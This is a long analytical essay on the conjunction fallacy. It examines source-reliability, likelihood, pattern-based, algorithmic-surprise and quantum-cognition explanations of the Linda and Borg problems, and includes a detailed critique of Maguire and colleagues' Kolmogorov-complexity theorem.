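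Now suppose the reader in a direct test treats the two statements as reports from separate sources, one saying T and the other saying T and F, each with a 0.5 chance of being reliable. Both reports then count as evidence for both statements. The probability of T rises to 0.78 and that of T&F to 0.76, so the bank teller is again more probable. To keep the reversal, the reader has to judge each statement as if the other were not there. That is coherent if the question is "how much would you believe this if it were all you had been told?", but that isn't the question in the standard Linda problem.

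If the source account explained the effect, we might therefore expect it to be weaker in direct tests. Tversky and Kahneman found no such difference among students without statistical training, and hardly any among Stanford doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. The doctoral students' average rank for T&F was 3.2 in the direct test and 3.1 in the indirect one, while T averaged 4.3 in both. In the direct test, 85% of these students ranked T&F above T. They may all have judged each statement on its own, but it is at least as likely that they were not thinking about sources at all.

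### Adding a third claim

Unlike most explanations of the effect, Bovens and Hartmann's account predicts that adding another plausible claim should make the source look more reliable and the effect more common, while adding an implausible one should do the opposite. With the figures used above, adding a claim with a probability of 0.9 raises the probability of the reported conjunction from 0.52 to 0.64. Adding one with a probability of 0.2 instead lowers it to 0.25, below the 0.43 for a single unlikely claim.

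Jarvstad and Hahn tested this on sixty undergraduates at Cardiff University. The students read about a man called Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and was good at mathematics. One group judged a likely claim, an unlikely claim and their conjunction. For a second group, the conjunction included an extra likely claim. For a third, it included an extra unlikely one, so that Bill was an accountant who plays jazz and surfs. The instructions suited the source account unusually well because they began "You are told one of the following" and asked how much the student would believe the statement "in each case". Every student saw all the statements, but this wording encouraged them to treat each as a separate report.

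Jarvstad and Hahn counted the effect whenever a student rated the conjunction above the least believable of its parts. It appeared in 12 of the 20 students who judged the ordinary conjunction (60%), 12 of the 20 with an extra likely claim (60%), and 9 of the 20 with an extra unlikely claim (45%). The drop to 45% is in the predicted direction, but with groups this small it could easily be chance. The extra likely claim was also a weak test, because students did not rate it reliably above 50 out of 100.

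An earlier experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, which Jarvstad and Hahn describe, also found no drop. Participants were given the probabilities of the parts and estimated only the conjunction. The effect appeared in 52% of those who judged one likely and one unlikely claim, and in 55% of those who also judged a second unlikely claim. Jarvstad and Hahn point out that people may handle stated probabilities differently from their own impressions, so this is only weak evidence against the account.

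The students' individual ratings are stronger evidence against Bovens and Hartmann's formula. Jarvstad and Hahn used them to compare it with two simpler ones. The first averages the ratings of the parts, so claims rated 0.2 and 0.9 give a conjunction of 0.55. The second, from the psychologist Robert Wyer, takes the halfway point between that average and the product of the parts, giving about 0.37 here. Wyer's formula came closest to the conjunction ratings, with a total squared error of 1.82, against 3.25 for Bovens and Hartmann's and 3.50 for simple averaging. Bovens and Hartmann's fit less well than Wyer's even though it was the only one with an adjustable number, the reliability of the source.

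Their formula's predictions of which students would show the effect were also right for only 30 of the 60. Since 33 students showed it, predicting it for everyone would have worked slightly better. And when Jarvstad and Hahn entered the average ratings for the ordinary conjunction, the formula put the conjunction below its unlikely part, whereas the students had put it above. However, Jarvstad and Hahn assumed that all 60 students trusted the source equally, which is unlikely and may have made the fit look worse than it should.

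Jarvstad and Hahn (2011) followed this up with three experiments in *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy*. In the first, adding statements again did not change the rate of the effect as predicted. In the second, people judged a source's reliability from how likely its statements were, which was consistent with the account. The third compared reliable and unreliable sources. On this account, the effect should be more common with reliable sources, for the same reason that it vanished at a 5% chance of reliability, but the experiment did not confirm this.

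The second experiment makes the other two more informative because people can evidently do the kind of reasoning that Bovens and Hartmann describe. They don't seem to use it in the Linda problem, or not enough to explain most of the effect, and its difficulty is not the reason. Hartmann's view seems to have changed. Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, still say that no fallacy occurs when people explicitly take the reliability of sources into account, but they treat the usual judgement as a genuine fallacy and look for another cause.

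### Which statement fits the description best?

The evidence can also differ between the two statements if people ask how probable the description is given each statement, rather than how probable each statement is given the description. The probability of the description given a statement is often called the inverse probability, or the likelihood of the statement.

Imagine 1,000 bank tellers, of whom 50 are active feminists. Linda's description fits 10 of the feminists and 19 of the other 950. The probability of the description is therefore 20% (10/50) given T&F and 2.9% (29/1,000) given T, so a feminist bank teller is about seven times as likely to fit the description as a bank teller in general. But only 10 of the 29 bank tellers who fit it are feminists, so someone who fits the description is still almost three times as likely to be a bank teller as to be a feminist bank teller.

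The conjunction rule does not apply to likelihoods, because each is conditional on a different statement. The likelihood for bank tellers is an average over feminist bank tellers and all other bank tellers, so the likelihood for feminist bank tellers can be higher than that average.

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) defends the Linda judgements on these grounds. It treats the description as data and the two statements as hypotheses, and argues that psychologists have confused probability with likelihood. The problem doesn't say how Linda was selected, and the paper argues that people who are unsure about this fall back on likelihoods, which is mathematically valid. It adds that people may be comparing the feminist bank teller with an unstated alternative, the bank teller who is not a feminist.

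If we don't know how Linda was selected, we have good reason to be unsure what probability to give T. She might be a random woman from the phone book, or a character a psychologist invented to sound like a feminist. But this uncertainty is not a reason to rate T&F as more probable than T, because a feminist bank teller is a bank teller however she was selected. So the likelihood reading can make people's answers reasonable only as answers to a different question.

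Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she seems more like an active feminist than like someone who works in a bank. 65% of the students chose the second argument. This looks much more like reasoning about how well a statement fits Linda than reasoning about its source. The result is also hard to explain if the whole effect is due to misunderstanding, since the students had just read an explanation of the intended reading in the first argument.

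Trpin and Hartmann propose that people judge how well the statements and the description explain each other. Linda's description poorly explains why she would be a bank teller, but the story makes more sense if she is also a feminist. They predict the same effect in a case that no one has tested. People would be told that an egg has hatched into a chick, then asked whether it is more probable that a hen was brooding on it or that the egg was fertilised and a hen was brooding on it. Trpin and Hartmann expect most people to choose the second.

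This is a good example of how easily fit and probability can differ, though not quite in the way Trpin and Hartmann suggest. Their calculation gives a brooded egg an 80% chance of hatching whether or not it was fertilised, but unfertilised hens' eggs don't produce chicks. A fertilised and brooded egg is therefore more likely to hatch than a brooded egg in general, so the likelihood reading favours the conjunction without needing a theory of explanation. Since the egg did hatch, it must have been fertilised, which makes the two statements equally probable. People who chose the conjunction would be wrong only in thinking it more probable.

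### Patterns instead of people

Momme von Sydow, a psychologist then at the University of Göttingen, suggested in *The Bayesian Logic of the Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) that people sometimes treat "A", "B" and "A and B" as rival descriptions of a whole situation and ask which is most probably right.

In one of von Sydow's examples, a school has 255 former pupils, all women. Of these, 102 are feminist bank tellers, 51 are bank tellers but not feminists, 52 are feminists but not bank tellers, and 50 are neither. In total, 60% are bank tellers and 40% are feminist bank tellers, so a randomly chosen woman is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller.

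But suppose we want to know which pattern produced the numbers. In von Sydow's scheme, the pure "bank tellers and feminists" pattern puts everyone in the first group. The pure "bank tellers" pattern divides everyone evenly between the first two groups, because it doesn't specify whether they are feminists. Real data rarely fit a pure pattern, so each pattern also has a noise level, the share of people scattered evenly over all four groups. At a noise level of 80%, the first pattern predicts 40% in the first group and 20% in each of the others, almost exactly as in this school. The second predicts 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The counts are about 5,800 times as probable under the first pattern as under the second. Von Sydow starts by giving every combination of pattern and noise level the same probability, then adds up the results over all noise levels and applies Bayes's theorem.

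The advantage almost disappears with a very small sample. If the four groups contain 2, 1, 1 and 1 women, the same proportions as before, then at 80% noise the counts are only about 1.2 times as probable under the first pattern as under the second.

Von Sydow showed 98 participants tables like these and asked which hypothesis about each school was most probable. They could also answer that none had better support than the others.

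| Women in the four groups (both, only bank teller, only feminist, neither) | "Bank tellers" | "Feminists" | "Bank tellers who are feminists" | None better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102, 51, 52, 50 | 17% | 17% | 42% | 25% |
| 102, 100, 50, 52 | 67% | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 6% | 19% | 65% |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 52% | 4% | 6% | 38% |

The answers follow the scheme quite closely. The conjunction is the most popular choice only where its pattern fits and the sample is large. Where bank tellers are evenly split between feminists and others, most people choose "bank tellers", although the number of feminist bank tellers is the same as in the first school. A general bias toward conjunctions does not easily explain this. People also cannot have overlooked the bank tellers who were not feminists, because the table gave their number.

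However, the hypotheses were that women from the school were "generally" bank tellers, or "generally" bank tellers who are active feminists. That wording strongly suggests a summary of a group. As summaries in von Sydow's sense, the two exclude each other, since the first means that the bank tellers are evenly split between feminists and non-feminists and the second does not. Neither is a special case of the other, so choosing the conjunction does not violate the conjunction rule. The experiment gives good evidence that people can judge patterns sensibly when asked to. But Linda is one woman, and "Linda is a bank teller" does not suggest an even split between feminists and non-feminists. To apply the scheme to her, we would have to assume that participants were thinking about women like Linda in general.

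### Borg's first set

Tversky and Kahneman anticipated the likelihood reading and thought that another of their problems ruled it out. In October 1980, a few months after the tennis player Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to suppose that Borg would reach the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes from most to least likely. The average ranks were 1.7 for "Borg will win the match", 2.2 for "Borg will lose the first set but win the match", 2.7 for "Borg will lose the first set", and 3.5 for "Borg will win the first set but lose the match". In this direct test, 72% ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set.

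To check how people understood these outcomes, Tversky and Kahneman gave 56 Stanford students possible set-by-set results of the match and asked which outcomes each result agreed with. Almost all of them read the outcomes in the standard way, counting a match in which Borg lost the first set and came back to win as one in which he lost the first set. So the participants probably did not take "loses the first set" to mean that he loses both the first set and the match, which would parallel the suggestion that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist".

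The evidence also counts against the likelihood reading. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it makes no sense to ask for the probability that Borg will reach the final given what happens in the final. He has to reach the final to lose a set in it, so the probability is 1 for every outcome, and likelihoods give no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

Jarvstad and Hahn note that Bovens and Hartmann's account cannot predict the Borg result either. They credit the point to *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori, 2007), which proposes that people track how far the evidence supports a statement. One obstacle is that a reliable source in Bovens and Hartmann's account reports only what is true, and in October 1980 nobody could have known what would happen in a match the following summer.

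The only remaining defense of the likelihood reading is that the relevant evidence might be Borg's record, which everyone knew, rather than the supposition that he reaches the final. Strong players are more likely than weak ones to recover from losing the first set, so a player who loses the first set but wins the match is more likely to have won five titles already than a player known only to lose the first set. This ranks the conjunction higher, as the participants did. But they would have had to interpret a request to rank next year's outcomes "from most to least likely" as a question about how well each outcome accounted for the titles Borg had already won.

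## Judging likelihood by how little the model must change

Tennis fans would have been surprised to hear that Borg had lost the first set of a Wimbledon final. They would have been less surprised to hear that he lost it and then won the match, because that fits what they already believed about him. Treating the less surprising outcome as more likely therefore gives the same ranking as Tversky and Kahneman's participants gave. The same reasoning could rank a feminist bank teller above a bank teller. Maguire and colleagues base their measure, subjective likelihood, on this idea and define it with the mathematics of data compression.

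### Description length and surprise

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, compare two results of tossing a coin thirty times: 100100010011010011011111111100 and thirty zeros. A fair coin produces either with the same probability, about one in a billion. But "print thirty zeros" fully describes the second result, while the first has no obvious description shorter than the sequence itself.

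The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print it. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference stays below a fixed number of bits for every string. The difference hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but for a string of six bits, the choice of language can affect K more than the choice of string does. No program can compute K for every string, so anyone who wants numerical values has to choose a simpler compression scheme.

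A probability model supplies another length to compare with K. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable outcomes, and an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Thirty tosses of a fair coin always take 30 bits. Maguire and colleagues put the shortest description of the thirty zeros at 18, which gives a randomness deficiency of 30 − 18 = 12. (They get 18 by counting the characters in "print thirty zeros", so the figure is only an illustration.)

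In their 2014 preprint, Maguire and colleagues add a surprise threshold, α, which is the deficiency an observer will tolerate before revising the model. An outcome x is typical under the model p if

> K(x | p) ≥ log₂(1/p(x)) − α,

and surprising if not. Here K(x | p) is the length of the shortest description for a computer that already has the model. With a threshold of 10 bits, the thirty zeros are just surprising enough to make the observer reconsider the coin. Someone who would never give up the model, whatever happened, would have an infinite threshold.

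### Two definitions of subjective likelihood

After a surprising outcome, the observer in the preprint looks for the shortest model that makes everything seen so far typical without simply memorising it. The score of the outcome depends on how long it takes to describe the new model to someone who has the old one:

> subjective likelihood = 2^(−K(new model | old model)).

An outcome scores 1 if it requires no change to the model, 1/8 if it requires a three-bit change, and about 1/1,000 if it requires a ten-bit change.

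The 2018 article uses a different measure. There, Maguire and colleagues define the surprise of an outcome as its deficiency divided by the length of its ordinary code:

> surprise = randomness deficiency / log₂(1/p(x)).

For the thirty zeros, the surprise is 12/30, or 0.4. They treat likelihood as the inverse of surprise but don't give a formula for the conversion. The simplest choice is one minus the surprise, which gives the zeros a likelihood of 0.6.

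These definitions can give different results. In an example from the 2019 article, someone sees a cloud shaped like a dog and finds the pattern striking but attributes it to chance. The surprise is high, so the 2018 likelihood is low, but the model doesn't change, so the 2014 score is 1. The 2014 score also changes abruptly at the threshold, while the 2018 measure changes gradually. If a hundred tosses have a deficiency of 5 bits and the threshold is 10, they are typical and score 1 under the 2014 definition, but have a surprise of 0.05 under the 2018 one.

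Maguire and colleagues calculate neither score for Linda, and it is hard to see what code they would use. But they say that Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti's Bayesian measure of surprise would serve equally well, and it is easy to apply to the settled and activist models from earlier. It measures how far an outcome shifts the models' weights. To calculate it, we multiply each model's new weight by log₂(new weight/old weight) and add up the results.

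| | T | T&F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, with equal starting weights | 0.06 | 0.014 |
| Shannon information, log₂(1/probability) | 4.1 bits | 6.2 bits |
| Shift in the weights of the two models | 0.35 bits | 0.06 bits |

Learning that Linda is a bank teller shifts the weights about six times as much as learning that she is a feminist bank teller. So the proposal gives the popular ranking, and a coherent reader could arrive at it while still giving T the higher probability.

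The table also shows a problem with how Maguire and colleagues justify the measure. They appeal to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for the principle that more likely outcomes carry less information. But Shannon's information depends only on an outcome's probability, so T&F can never carry less of it than T. T&F instead carries less information about which model is right. Maguire and colleagues' wording shifts between these two senses of information. In the preprint, they say the conjunction "contains more subjective information", which is the reverse of what their definition requires. In the 2018 article, they call it "less subjectively informative".

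### The theorem and its proof

Both papers contain the theorem behind the claim that the conjunction effect "is not a Fallacy". According to the theorem, for any computable probability measure over independent events and any surprise threshold, some conjunction is typical even though one of its parts is surprising. The conjunction then has a subjective likelihood of 1, and the surprising part has a lower one. Maguire and colleagues present this as showing that a conjunction can have a higher subjective likelihood than "either of its constituents", but the theorem establishes this for only one of them.

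The proof goes as follows.

1. Take a trial with m possible results, such as a toss or a throw, and repeat it n times independently. Choose a typical record of the results and call it y.
2. At least one result must occur n/m times or more. Call this result s and the number of times it occurs l.
3. Let x be the string made up of s repeated l times. It is more probable than y, because it leaves out all the other results.
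4. To describe x, it is enough to give the number l and the instruction "print s l times". For large l this takes fewer than 3 log₂ l bits.
5. Under the model, x has a code of c × l bits, where c is log₂(1/p(s)). This grows in proportion to l, while the description grows only with its logarithm. If the record is long enough, the gap is larger than α, so x is surprising and y is not.

Suppose y is a typical record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of which landed heads. Then x is a string of 500 heads. Its code is 500 bits long, but its description takes only about 27 bits, so its deficiency is about 473 bits. Almost anyone would find x surprising and y unremarkable.

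### Counting the positions

But the heads in the original record are scattered among tails, for example on tosses 1, 4, 5, 9 and so on, rather than 500 in a row. If the conjunction is "heads on toss 1, tails on toss 2, tails on toss 3 …", then the part containing only its heads is "heads on toss 1, heads on toss 4, heads on toss 5 …". Maguire and colleagues count the bits needed to state the result and how often it occurred, but not the bits needed to specify on which tosses it occurred.

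Unless the choice follows a pattern, specifying 500 tosses out of 1,000 takes about 995 bits, because there are so many ways to choose them. The part's code under the model is only 500 bits long, so the description saves nothing and the part is not surprising. The same happens with a die. If 6,000 throws produce 1,000 sixes, the code for the sixes is about 2,585 bits long, and specifying their positions takes about 3,894 bits.

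If the heads still follow some pattern that allows a short description of their positions, the whole record is surprising too. Suppose the part has a description, positions included, that is 50 bits shorter than its code. Adding the ordinary code for the remaining tosses gives a description of the whole record. For a record of known length, this also saves 50 bits, minus the few needed to join the two pieces. So if the whole record is typical, no part of it can be surprising by more than those few bits.

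Supposing that the observer was told the positions beforehand doesn't help. Heads on all 500 tosses named in advance would certainly be surprising, but the whole record would be even more surprising, because an observer with the list could describe it very briefly as heads on the listed tosses and tails on the others.

Once we count the positions, randomness deficiency obeys a rule much like the conjunction rule. Adding events to an outcome can lower its total deficiency by at most a few bits. The reversal in the proof is larger only because the proof replaces part of the record with a different string.

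Even without this problem, the theorem would have little bearing on Linda. It establishes that some suitable pair of strings exists, and the proof needs long ones. With a threshold of 10 bits and a fair coin, the string x must contain at least 24 heads, so the record has to be about 48 tosses long. The Linda problem has only one job and one political activity. With descriptions this short, the few bits that depend on the choice of language could determine which ranks higher. A defender would have to show that T is surprising and T&F typical under some code that plausibly represents what readers know about women like Linda, and Maguire and colleagues have not proposed such a code.

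The theorem also assumes independent events and a known probability measure, the conditions under which Maguire and colleagues say the conjunction rule holds. Uncertainty about the model enters only through the finite threshold. The theorem states that, under p, the conjunction is less probable than its part.

### Four heads and two tails

The same argument limits the claim by Maguire and colleagues that HHHHTT has less randomness deficiency than HHHH. The longer sequence's total deficiency can be lower by at most the number of bits needed to mark the end of the run of heads. For example, if a code describes HHHH in two bits, it saves two of the four. It can then describe HHHHTT in five bits, using the same two for the heads, one to mark the end of the run, and two for the tails. That saves one bit out of six. With sequences this short, a different code could give a different answer.

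Longer sequences make the comparison clearer. The table uses 3 log₂ l bits as the description length of a run of l identical tosses, as in the proof, and leaves out the few bits needed to join the pieces.

| Sequence | Code under a fair coin | Description | Total deficiency | Deficiency per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 heads | 400 bits | 26 bits | 374 bits | 0.94 |
| 400 heads, then 200 tails | 600 bits | 49 bits | 551 bits | 0.92 |
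| 400 heads, then 200 irregular tosses | 600 bits | 226 bits | 374 bits | 0.62 |

Adding 200 tails makes the total deficiency much larger, because the tails also form a pattern. Adding 200 irregular tosses leaves the total the same and lowers only the deficiency per bit, since the same saving is spread over a longer sequence. This is enough to show that the 2018 measure breaks the conjunction rule, because adding enough ordinary events to any patterned outcome makes it "more likely".

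Dividing the deficiency by the sequence's length is a strange way to measure what an observer has learned. Someone who saw 400 heads followed by 200 ordinary tosses would not go back to thinking that the first 400 were a fluke, but would probably conclude that someone had switched the coin. The total deficiency is a better guide to this kind of evidence, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum's *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness* helps explain why. It defines the apparent randomness of a sequence as the logarithm of its probability under a random source divided by its probability under a regular one. If a regular source produces each sequence X with probability 2^(−K(X)), then for a fair coin this logarithm is K(X) minus the length of the sequence, which is the total deficiency with its sign reversed and is not divided by the length.

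### Many outcomes that score 1

The 2014 score is not a probability measure either. Thirty tosses have about 1.07 billion possible results, and fewer than 1.05 million of them can have a description shorter than 20 bits, because there are fewer than 1.05 million descriptions that short. With a threshold of 10 bits, more than 99.9% of the results are therefore typical, and each of these scores 1. Their scores add up to over a billion, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

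Maguire and colleagues defend the score by suggesting that we ask how often an observation changes the observer's model by this much. Ordinary probability theory can answer this question. For thirty tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a result with a deficiency above 10 bits is less than 0.1%. But this is the probability of a whole class of outcomes, not of the particular one that occurred. "Something as surprising as T happens" can be rarer than "something as surprising as T&F happens" without violating the conjunction rule, since neither event is Linda having a certain job.

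Failing to add up does not by itself disqualify a measure of likelihood. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle built a theory of expectation on another measure that doesn't add up, potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be if something happened. He introduced it in *Expectation in Economics* in 1949, as *Potential surprise* (2010) recounts. Several rival outcomes can all have zero potential surprise, just as several results can all be typical.

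Shackle's measure nevertheless obeys a version of the conjunction rule. A statement that could come true in several ways is only as surprising as the least surprising of them. Linda could be a bank teller who is a feminist or one who isn't, so T cannot be more surprising than T&F. Maguire and colleagues cite Shackle as a forerunner, but their conclusion requires a measure on which a statement can be more surprising than one of the ways it could come true, which Shackle's theory rules out.

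### Do people's judgements follow surprise?

Fisk and Pidgeon (1998), in *Conditional probabilities, potential surprise, and the conjunction fallacy*, argue that people use surprise to judge conjunctions, whether or not they should. In two experiments, the conjunction effect was more common when one event made the other more probable, but the size of the increase made no direct difference. They also estimated how much weight people gave to the probability of one event given the other. In all twelve scenarios, the weight was greater when the events counted against each other. They say surprise theory predicts this and Tversky and Kahneman's account does not.

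Maguire and colleagues cite another result from this work, a correlation of −0.90 between judgements of probability and of potential surprise for conjunctions, across 45 statements. The correlation is strong, but almost any theory would predict it, because people who think something improbable will usually say it would surprise them. Like the 0.98 correlation between resemblance and probability, it also doesn't show which judgement came first.

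In later studies, the less likely part of a conjunction had the most influence on people's estimates of the whole. Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, had 224 people estimate probabilities for statements about Linda. Across 450 conjunction estimates, the less likely part had a standardised weight of 0.49 and the more likely part 0.28. Lu points out that this fits the potential surprise account, but also a model in which people average the two probabilities and give more weight to the lower one.

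John Fisk has since moved to an account that depends less on surprise. *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) proposes that most people start from the probability of the less likely part and adjust it up or down more or less at random, while the other part plays no obvious role. If so, people would rate T&F above T whenever they adjusted upward. This would count against Maguire and colleagues, whose account needs feminism to make the bank job less surprising. However, random adjustment alone does not easily explain why over 80% of Tversky and Kahneman's students rated T&F as more likely than T.

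Maguire and colleagues also cite the psychologist Katya Tentori and others, who found the effect more often when the description supported the added claim. Maguire and colleagues take this as a hint that the conjunction is less surprising. *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested the link between support and the effect on eighty people with five stories, including Linda's. People gave higher probabilities to claims with more support, but the amount of support was not significantly associated with how often the effect occurred.

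### Picking out the lottery ticket

Maguire and colleagues' main evidence that people use randomness deficiency comes from an experiment with lottery tickets, described most fully in their 2019 article. They bought two Irish National Lottery tickets with randomly selected numbers. One had 2, 8, 11, 19, 23 and 38, and the other had 6, 13, 17, 20, 43 and 44. They showed 130 undergraduates each ticket's numbers among four other sequences and asked them to rank the five by how likely each was to be the real ticket. The students did not know where the other four had come from.

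To measure how patterned a sequence was, the experimenters wrote a simple compression scheme based on the steps between successive numbers. A step of one takes 2 bits, a step of four takes 4, and any step above eight takes 8. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 needs only 12 bits. The tickets needed 31 and 30 bits, close to the average of 30.9 for 624 real draws.

The students ranked the real ticket first 64% of the time in one set and 66% in the other, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also tended to rank sequences with shorter descriptions lower. In the first set, descriptions averaged 28.2 bits for the sequences they ranked first and 18.4 bits for those they ranked last.

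However, the design favoured this strategy. A computer had generated random sequences for the other four options until it found some with descriptions of 15–18, 19–22, 23–26 and 27–29 bits, so all four were more patterned than the ticket. One from the shortest group is 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12. A student who always chose the least patterned sequence, as measured by the scheme, would have been right both times. If the other four had been ordinary random tickets, the same strategy would have done no better than guessing. It would have failed every time if they had all been unusually irregular, like 7, 13, 20, 29, 36, 45, which has a 43-bit description.

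The students couldn't have known this, but their choice was still sensible. Maguire and colleagues think it goes against classical probability, because someone applying that theory "would view all sequences as equally likely". The lottery is equally likely to produce each sequence, but the students had to say which one had come from the lottery. By Bayes's rule, the answer also depends on how likely the other source was to produce each sequence.

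Suppose a student suspects that whoever made up the other four sequences liked patterns, so that each bit saved by the scheme doubles a sequence's chance of being used. Let the five sequences have lengths of 31, 28, 24, 20 and 16 bits. The lottery is equally likely to produce each one, so its probability cancels out. The 31-bit sequence is then 8 times as likely to be the ticket as the 28-bit one and 128 times as likely as the 24-bit one, which gives it a probability of 88%. A student who was only half convinced that the others were patterned would be less confident but still choose the 31-bit sequence.

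So the experiment cannot distinguish subjective likelihood from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Maguire and colleagues partly accept this in the 2019 article, where they say the Bayesian and computational approaches are equivalent in the limit. The experiment also did not involve conjunctions, because each option was a complete set of six numbers and none was part of another.

Kolmogorov complexity also may not be the right starting point for describing what people notice. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that a short program can generate a sequence that nobody could tell from coin tosses. They had forty MIT students sort sequences of eight tosses into random and non-random. Students who saw the whole sequence at once responded to symmetry as well as repetition. For students who saw one toss at a time, adding symmetry did not reliably improve a model of their answers. How surprising a sequence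 is therefore depends partly on how people encounter it, which a universal measure leaves out.

### The reply from 1983

Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise in their original article, using almost the same examples. They wrote that four heads in a row are more surprising than four heads followed by two tails, and that a champion losing the first set is more surprising than a champion losing the first set but winning the match. They agreed that surprise does not follow the laws of probability, but gave three reasons for thinking that it doesn't properly explain the conjunction effect.

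They begin by saying it would be "patently absurd" to bet on the less surprising event in either pair. Maguire and colleagues answer that people who judge by subjective likelihood do not bet. Even if that is true, it implies that this measure does not show which event will happen more often.

Tversky and Kahneman's next reason was that nothing participants said in conversation with them suggested that the participants had taken "probable" to mean "unsurprising". Maguire and colleagues later questioned some of their own participants, and those who had chosen the conjunction said they had been looking for the "closest match" to the person described. Maguire and colleagues count this as a judgement of surprise, but it sounds at least as much like representativeness. It may be hard to tell the two apart by asking people what they were thinking.

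The last reason is the hardest to answer. The effect also appears when people estimate how many things of some kind there are, and surprise does not seem to matter in those estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words of a certain form they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and, in another group, 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. In a direct test about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack.

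Maguire and colleagues say that the conjunction rule does apply when a question is about frequencies, because there is then nothing to learn about an individual. On their own account, the students who broke the rule in the health survey made a mistake, and the same habit might well explain the answers about Linda. They could reply that the students in the survey were also unsure, since they did not know the men it described. But they would then have to give up the claim that questions about frequencies are not subject to the effect, and they still wouldn't have explained how people turn a feeling of surprise into a percentage.

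Tversky and Kahneman thought that preferring the conjunction could be reasonable in answer to a different question. If someone asks "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", T&F may be a better answer than T, because it gives more information about her and is only slightly less likely to be true. Here they favour the conjunction for being more informative, whereas Maguire and colleagues favour it for being less informative. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that students asked to rank statements by probability were answering a question about surprise or informativeness, but allowed that both might make the effect easier to produce and harder to remove.

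## Quantum models, in which the two questions share no single measure

Someone who answers a question about surprise or likelihood can still have one set of beliefs covering both Linda's job and her politics. In 2011, the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Emmanuel Pothos and their colleagues dropped the assumption that a single set of beliefs covers both. They proposed that "Is she a feminist?" and "Is she a bank teller?" can be incompatible questions, meaning that answering one changes the state of mind in which a person answers the other, so no single probability measure covers both.

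The mathematics comes from quantum mechanics, but the proposal does not require anything quantum to happen in the brain. If a physicist measures an electron's vertical spin and finds it up, measuring it again will never find it down. But if the physicist measures its horizontal spin in between, there is a one in four chance of finding left and then down, so "left and then down" is more probable than "down" measured straight away.

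### A worked example

We can picture a reader's beliefs as an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's axis. After the reader gives an answer, the arrow lies along that answer's axis.

Suppose Linda's description leaves the arrow at 0 degrees, with the "yes" axis for feminist at 30 degrees and the one for bank teller at 80. Then

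> P(T) = cos² 80° = 0.03
>
> P(F, then T) = cos² 30° × cos² 50° = 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31
>
> P(T, then F) = cos² 80° × cos² 50° = 0.03 × 0.41 = 0.01

The description points almost directly away from banking, but once a reader agrees that Linda is a feminist, the reader's belief state is only 50 degrees from the teller axis. The psychological idea is that a bank job seems less strange when the reader thinks of Linda mainly as a feminist, because feminists have all sorts of jobs.

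| Reader's answers | Feminist question first | Teller question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Teller but not feminist | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Feminist but not teller | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| No to both | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total for teller | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Each column is an ordinary probability measure, and the conjunction rule holds in both. The conjunction has the higher probability only if we compare the 0.31 in the first column with the 0.03 in the second. The reversal with reports from an unreliable source also came from comparing probabilities from two different situations.

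### Is "and then" the same as "and"?

The 0.31 is the probability that a reader says yes to the feminist question and then yes to the teller question. Franco (2007), in *The conjunction fallacy and interference effects*, calls this a "consecutive probability" and points out that incompatible questions have no unique joint probability. But in the Linda problem, Linda is a feminist and a bank teller exactly when she is a bank teller and a feminist, so neither 0.31 nor 0.01 is the probability of T&F in the sense that the conjunction rule uses.

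The order of the questions also determines whether the model produces the effect. Tversky and Kahneman's statement mentions the bank job first, and a reader who followed that order would arrive at a probability of 0.01. Busemeyer's group assumes that people start with the more probable part, whatever the wording, which may be true but is an extra assumption about how people read.

Direct tests raise a further difficulty. Suppose someone judges the conjunction first and their arrow stays on the feminist axis. They would then give T a probability of 0.41, above the 0.31 they gave the conjunction, and the effect would disappear. The model therefore predicts the effect here only if people return to their original picture of Linda before they judge T.

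### Could the judgement be rational?

Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017), in *The rational status of quantum cognition*, argue that the conjunction effect could be rational. They treat "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" asked together with "feminist" as different questions. A person can then give the conjunction a higher probability than "bank teller" on its own without contradiction, and no set of bets can guarantee that person a loss.

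They tested whether people treat the questions differently, using three stories and about 1,800 people recruited online. In the Linda story, one group estimated on a separate screen how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers. Another group answered the same question on a screen that also asked about feminists and feminist bank tellers. Because a few people gave very high figures, they compared averages on a logarithmic scale. Converted back, the averages were about 9 in 100 for the separate question and 11 in 100 for the combined screen.

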